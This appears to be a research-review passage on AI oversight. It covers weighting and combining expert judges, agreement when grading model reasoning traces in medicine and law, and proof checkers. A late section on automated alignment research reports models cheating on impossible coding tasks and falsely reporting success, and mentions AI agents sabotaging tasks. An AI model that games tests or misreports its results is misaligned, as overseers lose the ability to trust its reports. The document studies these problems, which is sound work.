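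Real traces are mostly sound, and judges are often better at one kind of trace than the other, so the overseer needs a separate weight for each verdict. A "fail" should count for ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate). For the pharmacologist with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, that is ln 8, or 2.08. A "pass" counts for ln(0.90 / 0.20), or 1.50, toward the trace being sound. If one trace in ten is faulty, the starting log-odds of a fault are ln(1/9), or −2.20, so after one "fail" from this pharmacologist the trace is still slightly more likely to be sound than faulty. A second "fail" from an equally good, independent judge would raise the probability that it is faulty to 88%.

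Like a plain majority, these weights don't correct for mistakes that judges share.

### Letting judges talk first

As an alternative, Bolger and Rowe propose discussion, in which judges with better arguments can persuade the others without anyone calculating weights. But a senior or forceful judge may persuade them instead. Researchers have developed several structured methods to get the benefits of discussion without this problem.

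In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without talking to one another directly. A facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, usually for a few rounds. Hanea, McBride and colleagues report that answers often move closer together without becoming more accurate, and that improvement seems to depend on including the experts' reasons in the summary.

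The IDEA protocol allows direct discussion but keeps the final answers private. Its name stands for four steps, which for the dosing trace could work like this:

1. Investigate: each pharmacologist studies the trace alone and gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability that it is faulty.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the estimates, and the pharmacologists compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings. One of them may point out that the formula needs a different weight.
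3. Estimate: each pharmacologist privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates with equal or performance weights. The pharmacologists don't have to agree.

The Sheffield framework also begins with private judgments, which a facilitator then shows to the group. But after discussing them, the experts work together on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so an expert can accept the result without giving up a personal opinion. The method doesn't require calculating weights, but the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and outsiders can't easily tell how much influence each expert had.

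Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader by a certain date. Most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who commented and shared more sources were more accurate overall. However, every group had a discussion, so reconsidering the question without one might have helped just as much. The participants who contributed more may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

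The same tournament gives some evidence about weights for yes-or-no questions, which are closer to a grader's verdicts than estimates of quantities are. From the third year, the researchers grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them. This group did better than the others, and performance weights improved its forecasts slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. The results are consistent with past performance predicting future performance, but they are too weak to settle whether performance weights beat equal ones.

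### Majority vote and adjudication

Developers of medical datasets face a similar choice when doctors disagree about a scan. They can take a majority vote or use adjudication, where the doctors discuss the case or another doctor decides. The lung ultrasound study used a majority vote of six specialists, while Forum AI sends disagreements to a senior expert.

Suppose three doctors each read 80% of scans correctly and make mistakes independently. They will all agree on 52% of the scans and split two to one on the rest. The majority is right on 80% of the split scans, which is no better than a single doctor's accuracy across all scans, and on 90% of scans overall. If a senior doctor who is right on 90% of the split scans decides those instead, overall accuracy rises to 94%.

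Having another doctor adjudicate therefore helps only if that doctor is right about the disputed scans more often than the majority would be. Disputed scans are probably harder than average, so an adjudicator's overall record may overstate their accuracy on them. Seed questions on which earlier panels split would give a better estimate. In this example, the adjudicator would also have to read 48% of the scans and would never see those on which all three doctors made the same mistake.

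Unlike voting, discussion can bring out evidence that most of the doctors missed. If only one of three doctors notices a tiny fracture, a majority vote will overrule the correct answer, but the other two may see the fracture once someone points to it. Discussion helps most when doctors have missed something like this, and less when they see the same thing but draw the line in different places. In that case, the more senior doctor may simply prevail. Asking for private verdicts before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, would show how often doctors changed their minds and in whose favour.

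### Weights without seed questions

Overseers who can't produce enough seed questions, especially for yes-or-no judgments, could instead weight judges by signs that usually go with good judgment. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 ways of combining probability estimates, most of them based on such signs. For example, these methods gave more weight to people who gave narrower ranges, changed their minds after discussion, wrote longer comments, or did better on a quiz about statistics and research methods.

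Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues' richest dataset came from a 2019 workshop, where mostly junior researchers in psychology and related fields judged whether 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Those replications had already taken place, so the answers were known. The Brier scores of the 21 methods were all between 0.11 and 0.15, and they don't consider any of the differences significant.

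Two of the methods gave more weight to people who offered more reasons, or a greater variety of them. A preliminary analysis had found that such people were more accurate, yet both methods had poor Brier scores compared with the rest. The participants had also discussed the findings in person, and may not have written down everything they said. The weights didn't account for whether the reasons were good, so the result doesn't rule out weighting AI graders by the quality of their explanations. But someone would first have to judge that quality, which raises the original question of whose judgment to use.

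The method that most often performed best used no information about individual judges. It averaged everyone's estimates and pushed the result towards 0 or 1, so an average of 70% moved closer to certainty. This worked because the average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. The researchers chose the strength of the push using the known answers, which an overseer with no seed questions couldn't do. On a set of traces with hidden errors that most judges miss, the same method would make wrong verdicts more confident.

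### An experiment with AI graders

None of these studies tested people who grade a model's reasoning, so Bolger and Rowe's demand for experiments is especially relevant here. In a useful experiment, each specialist on a panel would grade seed traces with known errors, and then new traces with different kinds of error. The researchers could then use the same verdicts to compare a plain majority, log-odds weights, and the best scorer alone. They should report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

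Researchers could test the effect of discussion by randomly assigning some panels to discuss the traces and having members of the others review them again alone. The forecasting tournament lacked this comparison. Researchers with no stake in any of the methods should choose the traces and set the analysis plan in advance.

The comparison should also allow each method the same amount of judging time. A pharmacologist who spends ten minutes on each of 160 seed traces uses nearly 27 hours before grading anything new. With equal weights, the overseer could spend those hours on more verdicts, and the comparison should count them. Performance weights are more likely to be worth the time if the same judges go on to grade thousands of traces than if they grade a few hundred.

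Weighting judges by performance would be worth the extra work if, in several fields, it caught more of the new errors than equal weighting did at the same false-alarm rate and cost. If it helped only when the new errors resembled the seeded ones, an overseer would have to keep writing new seed traces as models changed. If it made no difference, the overseer could use the seed questions just to exclude judges who can't do the task, and count the rest equally.

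## Whether judges who agree on answers also agree on reasoning

Every method of combining verdicts treats two judges who fail the same trace as agreeing, even if they object to different steps. One pharmacologist might fail the dosing trace for using the wrong weight. Another might miss that error but fail the trace because it includes no check for worsening kidney function. An overseer who wants to correct the model, or to decide whether to trust it with the next patient, needs to know which step was wrong.

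### How grading reasoning differs from grading an answer

A right answer can rest on a bad step, so it may be weak evidence of good reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom-of-expression cases and to give its reasons. Three senior law students rated how thorough the reasons were compared with the Court's own. The ratings averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.08. Predicting the ruling took little reasoning, though, because the Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases. The ratings were also noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

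Experts can also reach the same answer through different reasoning. One pharmacologist might estimate kidney function with a formula, while another works from the level of the drug in the patient's blood. A judge who expects the formula could mark the second pharmacologist's reasoning as missing a step.

Judges also have to decide what counts as a step and what counts as an error. If a trace uses the wrong weight but every later step follows correctly from it, a judge could count one error or several. Errors are also hard to classify. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) used an AI grader to sort the mistakes that twelve models made on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The grader found evidence of more than one type of error in half of the 1,546 wrong solutions. Beesetty's software kept only the first type that matched, so changing the order of the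 checks moved one type's share of the failures from 26% to as much as 76%.

A trace also may not show what produced the answer. In the law study, more than half of the text GPT-5.4 generated was hidden reasoning, so the students could grade only the argument it presented.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Beesetty was mainly interested in one type of error, in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the eleven languages checked 179 solutions. Their agreement with the AI grader (kappa) was 0.932 on whether the answer was right. On whether the model had made this type of error, agreement was only 0.093 across the 142 solutions that the native speakers judged wrong.

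A second native speaker of each language rated the same 142 solutions. On the 121 for which both people gave a definite answer, their agreement had a kappa of 0.659. Counting the second person's "unclear" answers as "yes" lowers kappa to 0.467, which is still far above either person's agreement with the machine grader.

Beesetty then gave the same AI model the instructions that the people had used. On the 106 solutions where the model gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group of people rose from a kappa of 0.147 to 0.636. The model's original instructions had a broader definition and no example, and required the grader to check every solution for every type of error. Much of the apparent disagreement about reasoning therefore came from the difference in instructions. However, these were school mathematics problems and the raters were not specialists, so people may agree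 less about reasons in medicine or law.

In *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 35 traces from a model that diagnoses problems in mothers and children.

| Did the trace have this feature? | Clinician 1: yes | Clinician 2: yes | Both: yes | Agreed, out of 35 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | 21 | −0.02 |
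| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 | −0.05 |
| Gave a finding the wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 | −0.05 |
| Invented a finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0.00 |
| Answer consistent with the reasoning | 26 | 34 | 25 | 25 | −0.05 |

Overthinking had the highest kappa of the six, perhaps partly because its definition was specific. A trace had to go through the possible diagnoses at least three times without adding new information. Even so, the clinicians agreed on only 22 traces. Both flagged 7, and 13 others were flagged by just one clinician.

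The clinicians seem to have agreed more about the answers. Each accepted or rejected an automatic verdict on each diagnosis, and their replies imply that they agreed on whether the diagnosis was right in 28 cases, with a kappa of about 0.61. The paper's own figure of 0.298 measures whether they disputed the same verdicts. But both clinicians could see the automatic verdict, which may have made their judgments more alike. Adewuyi and colleagues also mostly chose cases that the model got wrong, so the figures don't describe its ordinary work.

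Some of the kappas near zero reflect how rarely the clinicians used a flag. Still, they flagged four traces between them for missing critical information, and no two of them flagged the same trace. An overseer who hired only one clinician would have sent different traces back for correction depending on which one they hired.

### Lawyers and radiologists grading step by step

Lawyers agreed much more in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces LEGIT, a dataset of about 24,000 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues. One tree has a claim at the top that an insurer must pay out after a death. The levels below it contain the issues that decide the claim, such as whether the death was a sudden, chance accident with an external cause. For each issue, the tree gives the parties'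 arguments and the court's conclusion.

A model gets only the facts and the claim, and must predict the ruling and explain it. Graders then mark, yes or no, whether the explanation covers each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. The right ruling earns 5 points, covering the issues earns up to 2, and reaching the right conclusions on them earns up to 3.

Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, graded traces for the same 44 problems, with 300 issues in total. Krippendorff's alpha between the groups was 0.87 on the total score. But half of that score is all-or-nothing credit for the ruling, so the figure partly measures agreement about the answer. The lawyers also had the court's conclusions in front of them, so they judged whether a trace matched those conclusions rather than deciding what good reasoning in the case would be.

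Even matching took legal knowledge. The GPT and Gemini models that graded the same traces agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.20 for the smallest Gemma model. Lee and colleagues compared one Gemini grader with the lawyers in detail and found it too lenient, because it accepted concepts that sounded similar but were legally different.

*BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on each step separately. The benchmark tests whether models can interpret a series of brain scans taken over time. Two neuroradiologists independently used a five-point scale to grade two models' answers on ten tumour cases, each divided into six steps. Their weighted kappa was 0.82 overall but varied widely between steps.

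| Step | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Locate the main abnormality | 0.86 |
| Identify the first change between scans | 0.79 |
| Describe how the abnormality changed | 0.94 |
| Follow the extent of disease across the scans | 0.75 |
| Give the latest status | 0.65 |
| Combine everything into a final assessment | 0.31 |

Each figure comes from only ten answers, so the exact order of the steps could easily change in a larger study. One neuroradiologist also rescored the answers after the researchers had settled the rubric, which may have raised agreement.

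Lan and colleagues attribute the low figure for the final assessment to its ambiguity and the amount of evidence it must combine. Poor performance by the models could also explain it. In the full benchmark, the best of the leading models passed an automatic check on only about 7% of final assessments. If the neuroradiologists gave nearly all of these answers low grades, kappa could be low even if they seldom disagreed by much. Lan and colleagues have released the individual grades, so other researchers can check this. Until someone does, an overseer shouldn't rely on the overall 0.82 for the final assessment, which is the part a doctor is most likely to act on.

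### When 97% agreement is barely better than chance

The law students in Raina and colleagues' study had the opposite problem, because they marked nearly every step as present. In freedom-of-expression cases, the Court asks whether a state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The students judged whether each of these four steps was present in 60 responses. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14.

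The published averages imply that only 13 of the 720 votes (1.8%) were for "missing". Two students who each randomly marked that share of steps as "missing" would agree about 96.5% of the time. The actual students agreed about 0.5 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 3.5, which gives the kappa of 0.14.

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact and conclude that the students agreed strongly. This is true of the steps that were present, but the combined figure hides a large difference:

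| One student's verdict | How often another student agreed |
|---|---|
| Present | 98% |
| Missing | 15% |

The three students never all marked the same step as missing. Thirteen votes are too few to show that law students are bad at noticing missing steps, but they give no reason to think the students are good at it.

An overseer in this position should report agreement on passes and on fails separately, as in the table, in addition to adding faulty traces and publishing the raw counts.

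Switching to another statistic won't solve the problem. One variant, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that chance agreement on yes-or-no items is 50%. The law students would get an excellent score of 0.94, but we still couldn't learn anything from it about missing steps. The variant was more useful in Beesetty, where it was 0.014 for the native speakers and the AI grader. They had agreed on only 50.7% of the solutions, so lopsided data could not explain their low kappa.

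The students' ratings of thoroughness were also bunched near the top of the scale. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Three AI judges agreed with one another more, with an alpha of 0.41, yet each judge's correlation with the students' average rating was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were reliable but not valid. That may be too harsh, because the students' ratings were so noisy that even a perfect judge's correlation with their average would be expected to reach only about 0.48. An overseer should check how reliable the human ratings are before using them to reject an AI judge.

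### What raises agreement

Judges tend to agree more about small steps than about a whole trace. Besides the brain-scan results, some evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who had ten AI models grade the same legal traces in two ways. The models agreed more when they graded issue by issue than when they gave each trace a single mark from 0 to 10, even though they had the court's full judgment when giving the single mark. Lee and colleagues didn't run this comparison with lawyers.

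The best evidence for explicit criteria is Beesetty's second experiment, because only the instructions changed while the model and the solutions stayed the same. Writing such criteria takes work. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), legal experts judged whether passages highlighted by software supported a court's ruling. Four experts first spent four rounds, covering twelve cases, marking passages independently, discussing their disagreements and rewriting the guidelines to settle questions such as what "supports" means. Lee and colleagues also gave lawyers precise instructions. A trace covered an issue if it made a legally equivalent argument, but when the court had awarded money, the amount and the date from which interest ran had to match exactly.

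Judges also need the full context. The native speakers and the AI grader in Beesetty's study disagreed about only four answers, and some of the text was cut off in all four. In two, Beesetty had shortened the native speaker's copy so that it ended before the final answer.

Missing context can also make a sound step look wrong. One of the mathematics problems asked what percentage of some dogs had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out that one owner's puppies were spotted, which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%, but the answer key still had 89%. The AI grader marked 27 of 32 solutions to the two versions of this problem as dropping or misusing information. The two groups of native speakers did so for 4 and 8.

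In the law study, a similar gap affected a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The Court accepted that withholding them was lawful because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 didn't have the parties' submissions, so it couldn't have known that they agreed on this point. A grader who compares a trace with an expert's reasoning should first check that the model and the expert had the same information.

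### What a rubric can leave out

A rubric can also produce agreement by leaving out the questions on which experts disagree. Lee and colleagues wanted cases where the law determined the ruling, so they excluded criminal cases, in which Korean judges can choose a sentence within a range. They also removed civil judgments containing terms such as "negligence rate" or "compensation for pain and suffering". This makes sense for a benchmark that needs fixed answers. But deciding how much each driver was at fault for an accident is ordinary legal work, and the lawyers' alpha of 0.87 doesn't measure how well they would agree on it.

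The same thing could happen with the dosing trace. If pharmacologists keep disagreeing about whether the kidney risk is acceptable, an overseer could delete that item from the rubric. Agreement would rise, but the rubric would no longer cover the question that matters most to the patient.

Rubrics taken from one expert's reasoning can also penalise other sound arguments. In LEGIT, a reasoning trace earns points only for the ruling and the issues the court discussed, so a good argument the court never considered gets no credit.

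Models trained on a rubric may learn to avoid difficult questions too. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise the LEGIT score, it reached more correct conclusions but covered fewer issues. They suggest it learned to stick to straightforward issues, because a mistake on a subtle one could lead it to the wrong ruling.

To limit these problems, an overseer can keep the contested lines in the rubric and report agreement on them separately. The rubric should also have an open line where judges can describe errors nobody anticipated.

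### Which parts each kind of judge can check

None of these studies had lay judges or crowds grade specialist traces step by step, so any division of the work is partly a guess. For the dosing trace, a sensible starting point would be:

| Part of the trace | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Copied numbers, arithmetic, whether cited passages exist | A crowd | The patient's notes and the cited sources |
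| Points that a written criterion settles, such as which weight the formula needs | A lay judge | A precise rubric and the full case |
| The choice of formula, missing steps, unfamiliar arguments | A specialist | The full case and room to explain |
| The final recommendation | Several specialists | The full case and separate lines for facts and values |

A crowd with access to the case file could confirm that cited paragraphs exist, but it would struggle to tell which of them mattered. In the law study, every paragraph number that GPT-5.4 cited was real, but the model cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13.

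A good rubric helps a lay judge, as long as the criteria don't depend on specialist distinctions. The criterion "makes a legally equivalent argument" does depend on them, and a lay judge could easily confuse similar legal concepts, as the Gemini model did.

Missing steps are harder to catch because there is no error on the page to notice. In the Turkish case, the Court accepted the restriction partly because prison staff could not reasonably search large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. A lay judge could have spotted the omission by comparing the trace with the Court's judgment. In live use there is no judgment yet, so the overseer needs someone who knows what the trace should have considered.

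An overseer also needs specialists to judge the final recommendation, but the brain-scan study suggests that they may agree least on this step. The overseer should therefore get at least two independent verdicts on it, even if one specialist is enough for the earlier steps.

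## Whether experts can still set the standard when models outperform them

Two specialists who independently reject a model's recommendation can both be wrong while the model is right. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that makes this a practical concern in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step and orders tests before it names a diagnosis. As Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, it does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these figures:

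| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases, physicians using textbooks and the web | 83% | 36% |
| The same cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

### Why agreement with physicians would penalise correct answers

The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the researchers had a published diagnosis to score against. Suppose an overseer had no such diagnoses and scored the system by its agreement with a physician who is right on 36 cases in 100. The system is right on 83, so the overseer would mark at least 47 of its correct answers as mistakes because the physician got those cases wrong. A system that copied the physician, errors included, would score 100%, while one that was always right would score 36%.

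Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), which covers an earlier study in *Science*, describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. An AI model reads the records and suggests that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, has led to inflammation of the heart. The model is right, but an overseer who used the team's opinion as the standard would mark its answer wrong.

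Asking more physicians and taking their most common answer might help. Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be right more than half the time, but only when there are two possible answers. With dozens of possible diagnoses, the most common answer could be correct even if only 36% of physicians named the right disease, as long as the rest were scattered across many wrong ones. This fails when a case misleads most physicians in the same way, as hard cases often do.

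The 36% also understates what experts can do. 박 cites a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, while specialists or teams normally handle such cases. The study also measured how often physicians found a diagnosis, not how often they could check one. A physician who missed a diagnosis may still recognise it as correct once the model names it and points to the evidence. Physicians had also worked out the published diagnoses that set the standard the system met, presumably with more time and information than anyone had in the test.

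### Agreeing with experts as well as experts agree with one another

Researchers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for judges of research ideas in *InsightPro*. Three human experts scored 72 AI-written ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using the model as a judge.

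That comparison sets a low bar, because noise affects both sides when two experts are compared. Suppose each expert's score is an opinion that experts in the field share, plus some random noise, and that all experts are equally noisy. The correlation between two experts, r, is then the share of the variation in their scores that comes from the shared opinion. A judge who knew the shared opinion exactly would have no noise, so the only noise in the comparison would be the expert's:

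highest possible correlation with one expert = √r = √0.57 = 0.75

The paper doesn't say whether 0.59 is GPT-6 Astra's average correlation with each expert or its correlation with the experts' average score. This matters because averaging three experts removes much of their noise and raises the ceiling. The same assumptions give approximate figures for both cases:

| Judge | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the average of three experts |
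|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the shared opinion | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| One more expert | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, if 0.59 refers to this comparison | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In the first case, GPT-6 Astra follows the shared opinion about as well as one more expert would, and in the second it does worse. In both cases it is well below the ceiling. Its deviations may also be harder to average out than an expert's, because a model that misjudges one kind of idea may do so every time the overseer runs it.

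Of the six qualities, soundness is the closest to what an overseer checks in a reasoning trace. It was the hardest for everyone to agree on, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Liu and colleagues also expanded some of the ideas into detailed plans without changing their core. In one version of their system, the average soundness score from two AI judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. A fuller argument may deserve a higher score, but a model trained on such scores could learn to add detail instead of fixing its logic.

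Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, compared choices instead of scores. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each chose between two AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5's choices matched 68% of the 50 human choices, while two people who had seen the same pair agreed 58% of the time. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the model follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

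There is also a limit to how often a judge can match individual experts' choices. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular report in a pair, two experts chosen at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Agreement of 58% corresponds to m = 0.70, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. So even a judge who always knew which report most experts would prefer could expect to match at most about 70% of individual choices.

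GPT-5.5's score of 68% was close to the 70% ceiling, which supports the conclusion. But the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 54% to 80%, which includes both the ceiling and the experts' 58%. The study was too small to show whether GPT-5.5 performed more like an average expert or a perfect predictor of expert opinion. The published figures also imply that the five experts were unanimous on at most three of the ten pairs, so there was often little consensus to follow.

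Even a judge that agrees with the experts as much as possible would repeat any mistake they all share, and a judge that avoided those mistakes would agree with the experts less. To detect such mistakes, the overseer needs some items whose answers don't come from the experts.

Neither study could detect favouritism towards AI, because AI wrote every idea and report in them. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI judge could rank AI-written ideas exactly as experts do and still overrate them all relative to human ones. Overseers who plan to compare AI and human work should therefore test the judge on both.

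### Outcomes and proof checkers

An overseer can rely less on opinion when answers can be checked against events or by computer. In medicine, the obvious standard is patient outcomes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish these, and that the company plans a hospital study.

Outcomes are more useful for judging a method of choosing doses than for judging a single dose, because a well-chosen dose sometimes harms a patient and a careless one often doesn't. If 11% of patients suffered kidney damage on the doses doctors usually choose and 8% on the doses a model chooses, a randomised trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

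Experts still have to choose which outcomes to count and how long to wait for them. They often have to interpret those outcomes too. A biopsy may settle a disputed diagnosis, but a pathologist has to read it, and pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings.

Mathematics and parts of software engineering have a faster standard, the proof checker. This is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The author's credentials don't matter, and a reviewer can trust the proof without being able to follow it.

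The reviewer has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone translates a conjecture carelessly with this subtraction, a model could prove the formal version while the intended claim is still open or false. Experts should also check whether the proof assumes any extra axioms, and whether anything satisfies the theorem's conditions, because any claim about objects that don't exist is trivially true. They also have to judge whether the result matters.

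The dosing case has the same gap. A programmer could prove that dosing software always applies its kidney formula correctly and never exceeds the published maximum dose. But if the specification uses the patient's full weight in that formula, the proof checker will accept the proof and the software will still overestimate how well the kidneys work. A pharmacologist therefore needs to read the specification, though not the proof.

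### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some hard questions have no outcome yet, and no one person knows enough to answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each specialist for less than the full answer. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't a heart disease.

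The method needs questions with a fixed number of possible answers, K, and a specialist for each answer. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks them only whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the correct answer. If not, the overseer has ruled out one wrong answer and can check whether the model chose it.

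Avoiding the ruled-out answer isn't the same as being right, because the model could have chosen another wrong one. But the random choice of specialist makes it possible to correct for this. When the model is wrong, the specialist's "no" is equally likely to rule out any of the K − 1 wrong answers, so it hits the model's answer once in K − 1 times. If q is how often the model chooses the ruled-out answer, then:

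accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

Suppose each of 200 cases has four possible diagnoses, and specialists have ruled out one in each case without having to identify the correct one. The model chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 20 cases, so q is 0.10 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for 200 cases with known diagnoses. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n known answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) ruled-out ones, where K is the number of possible diagnoses. Matching 200 known diagnoses would therefore take about 770 ruled-out ones here, or about 2,500 if there were ten possible diagnoses. The overseer can reduce the margin to about 8 points by also using the cases in which the specialist said yes. Random assignment should produce about 67 of these for every 200 noes.

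The assignment has to be random. If the overseer sent each case to the specialist for the most tempting wrong diagnosis, specialists would rule out the model's wrong answers too often, and the estimate would be too low.

The method also assumes that specialists are right about their own fields. If they wrongly say no in one in ten of the cases where their field contains the answer, a model that is always right on four-option questions would have an estimated accuracy of only about 90%. So the method can still penalise a model for being right when its judges are wrong, though far less than a score based on agreement with a physician who is right 36% of the time.

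Some answers belong to more than one field. In the scenario Michigan Public describes, lupus had inflamed the heart, so a cardiologist and a lupus specialist could both reasonably say the answer belongs to their field. The method also covers only multiple-choice answers. Yin and colleagues tested it on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and used the estimated accuracy to guide the automatic design of AI agents. They didn't use it to grade reasoning. A specialist could reject a step in a reasoning trace as impossible, but the formula wouldn't apply because a trace has no fixed list of alternatives.

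### Research questions without clear answers

Some research tasks have neither a list of options to choose from nor an outcome that arrives in time to check the work against. This problem arises in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers plan to have AI agents do more and more of this work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a new system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

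They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much a test researchers can run, such as a test of honesty, reveals about behaviour they can't safely observe. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

Suppose three studies each find a result that is five times as likely if a system is safe as if it isn't. If the odds start even and the studies are independent, together they raise the probability that the system is safe to 99%. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one study, which would raise it only to 83%. A reviewer could check each study, find nothing wrong, and still accept an overconfident conclusion.

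Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to share them. Agents may produce more evidence than reviewers can untangle and eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. Some of today's failures are easier to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

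In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers miss. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned because of new experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on later work to correct their errors, because developers could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

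Bowkis and colleagues conclude that human feedback is not enough to train agents for these tasks. They also doubt that existing forms of structured deliberation, such as debate, will be enough, because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. They still consider better oversight one of the two leading options. The other is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over.

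Some evidence supports a more hopeful view of deliberation. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from different companies judged questions separately, then exchanged short messages until they agreed. The four kinds of task included reviewing 100 submissions to an AI conference and spotting sabotage by an AI agent. On all four, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers. Groups of copies of one model did not benefit from discussion. This fits the concern about shared mistakes and suggests that mixing models could reduce them.

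However, each task had an answer to score against. For the conference papers, that answer was the human reviewers' decision, and the researchers used only papers that reviewers had either rejected or chosen for oral presentation. The discussion made the models better at predicting expert opinion on fairly clear cases, which is different from recognising good research that experts would overlook.

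Critics of the argument can also point out that few fields have as little safe feedback as alignment research. Doctors usually learn whether a patient recovered, and engineers can test a part until it breaks, so overseers in such fields can score judges against the results. Alignment researchers can do the same for questions that eventually get answered, such as whether a finding holds for the next model. But a judge's record on those questions is only indirect evidence of how well they judge questions that never get answered.

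## How to choose and combine judges for a given task

Drug dosing is easier to oversee than alignment research because an overseer can check many of the answers today. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 reasoning traces about drug doses and wants to know how many contain an error and fix as many of those as possible. The available pharmacologists have time to review only about 300, so other judges have to make a first pass. The overseer has to choose these judges, measure how good they are, and decide which traces the pharmacologists should see.

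### Sorting the questions and writing the rubric

The overseer first separates facts from values and adds a separate line to the rubric for how much kidney risk is acceptable. In the numbers below, "error" means a mistake of fact.

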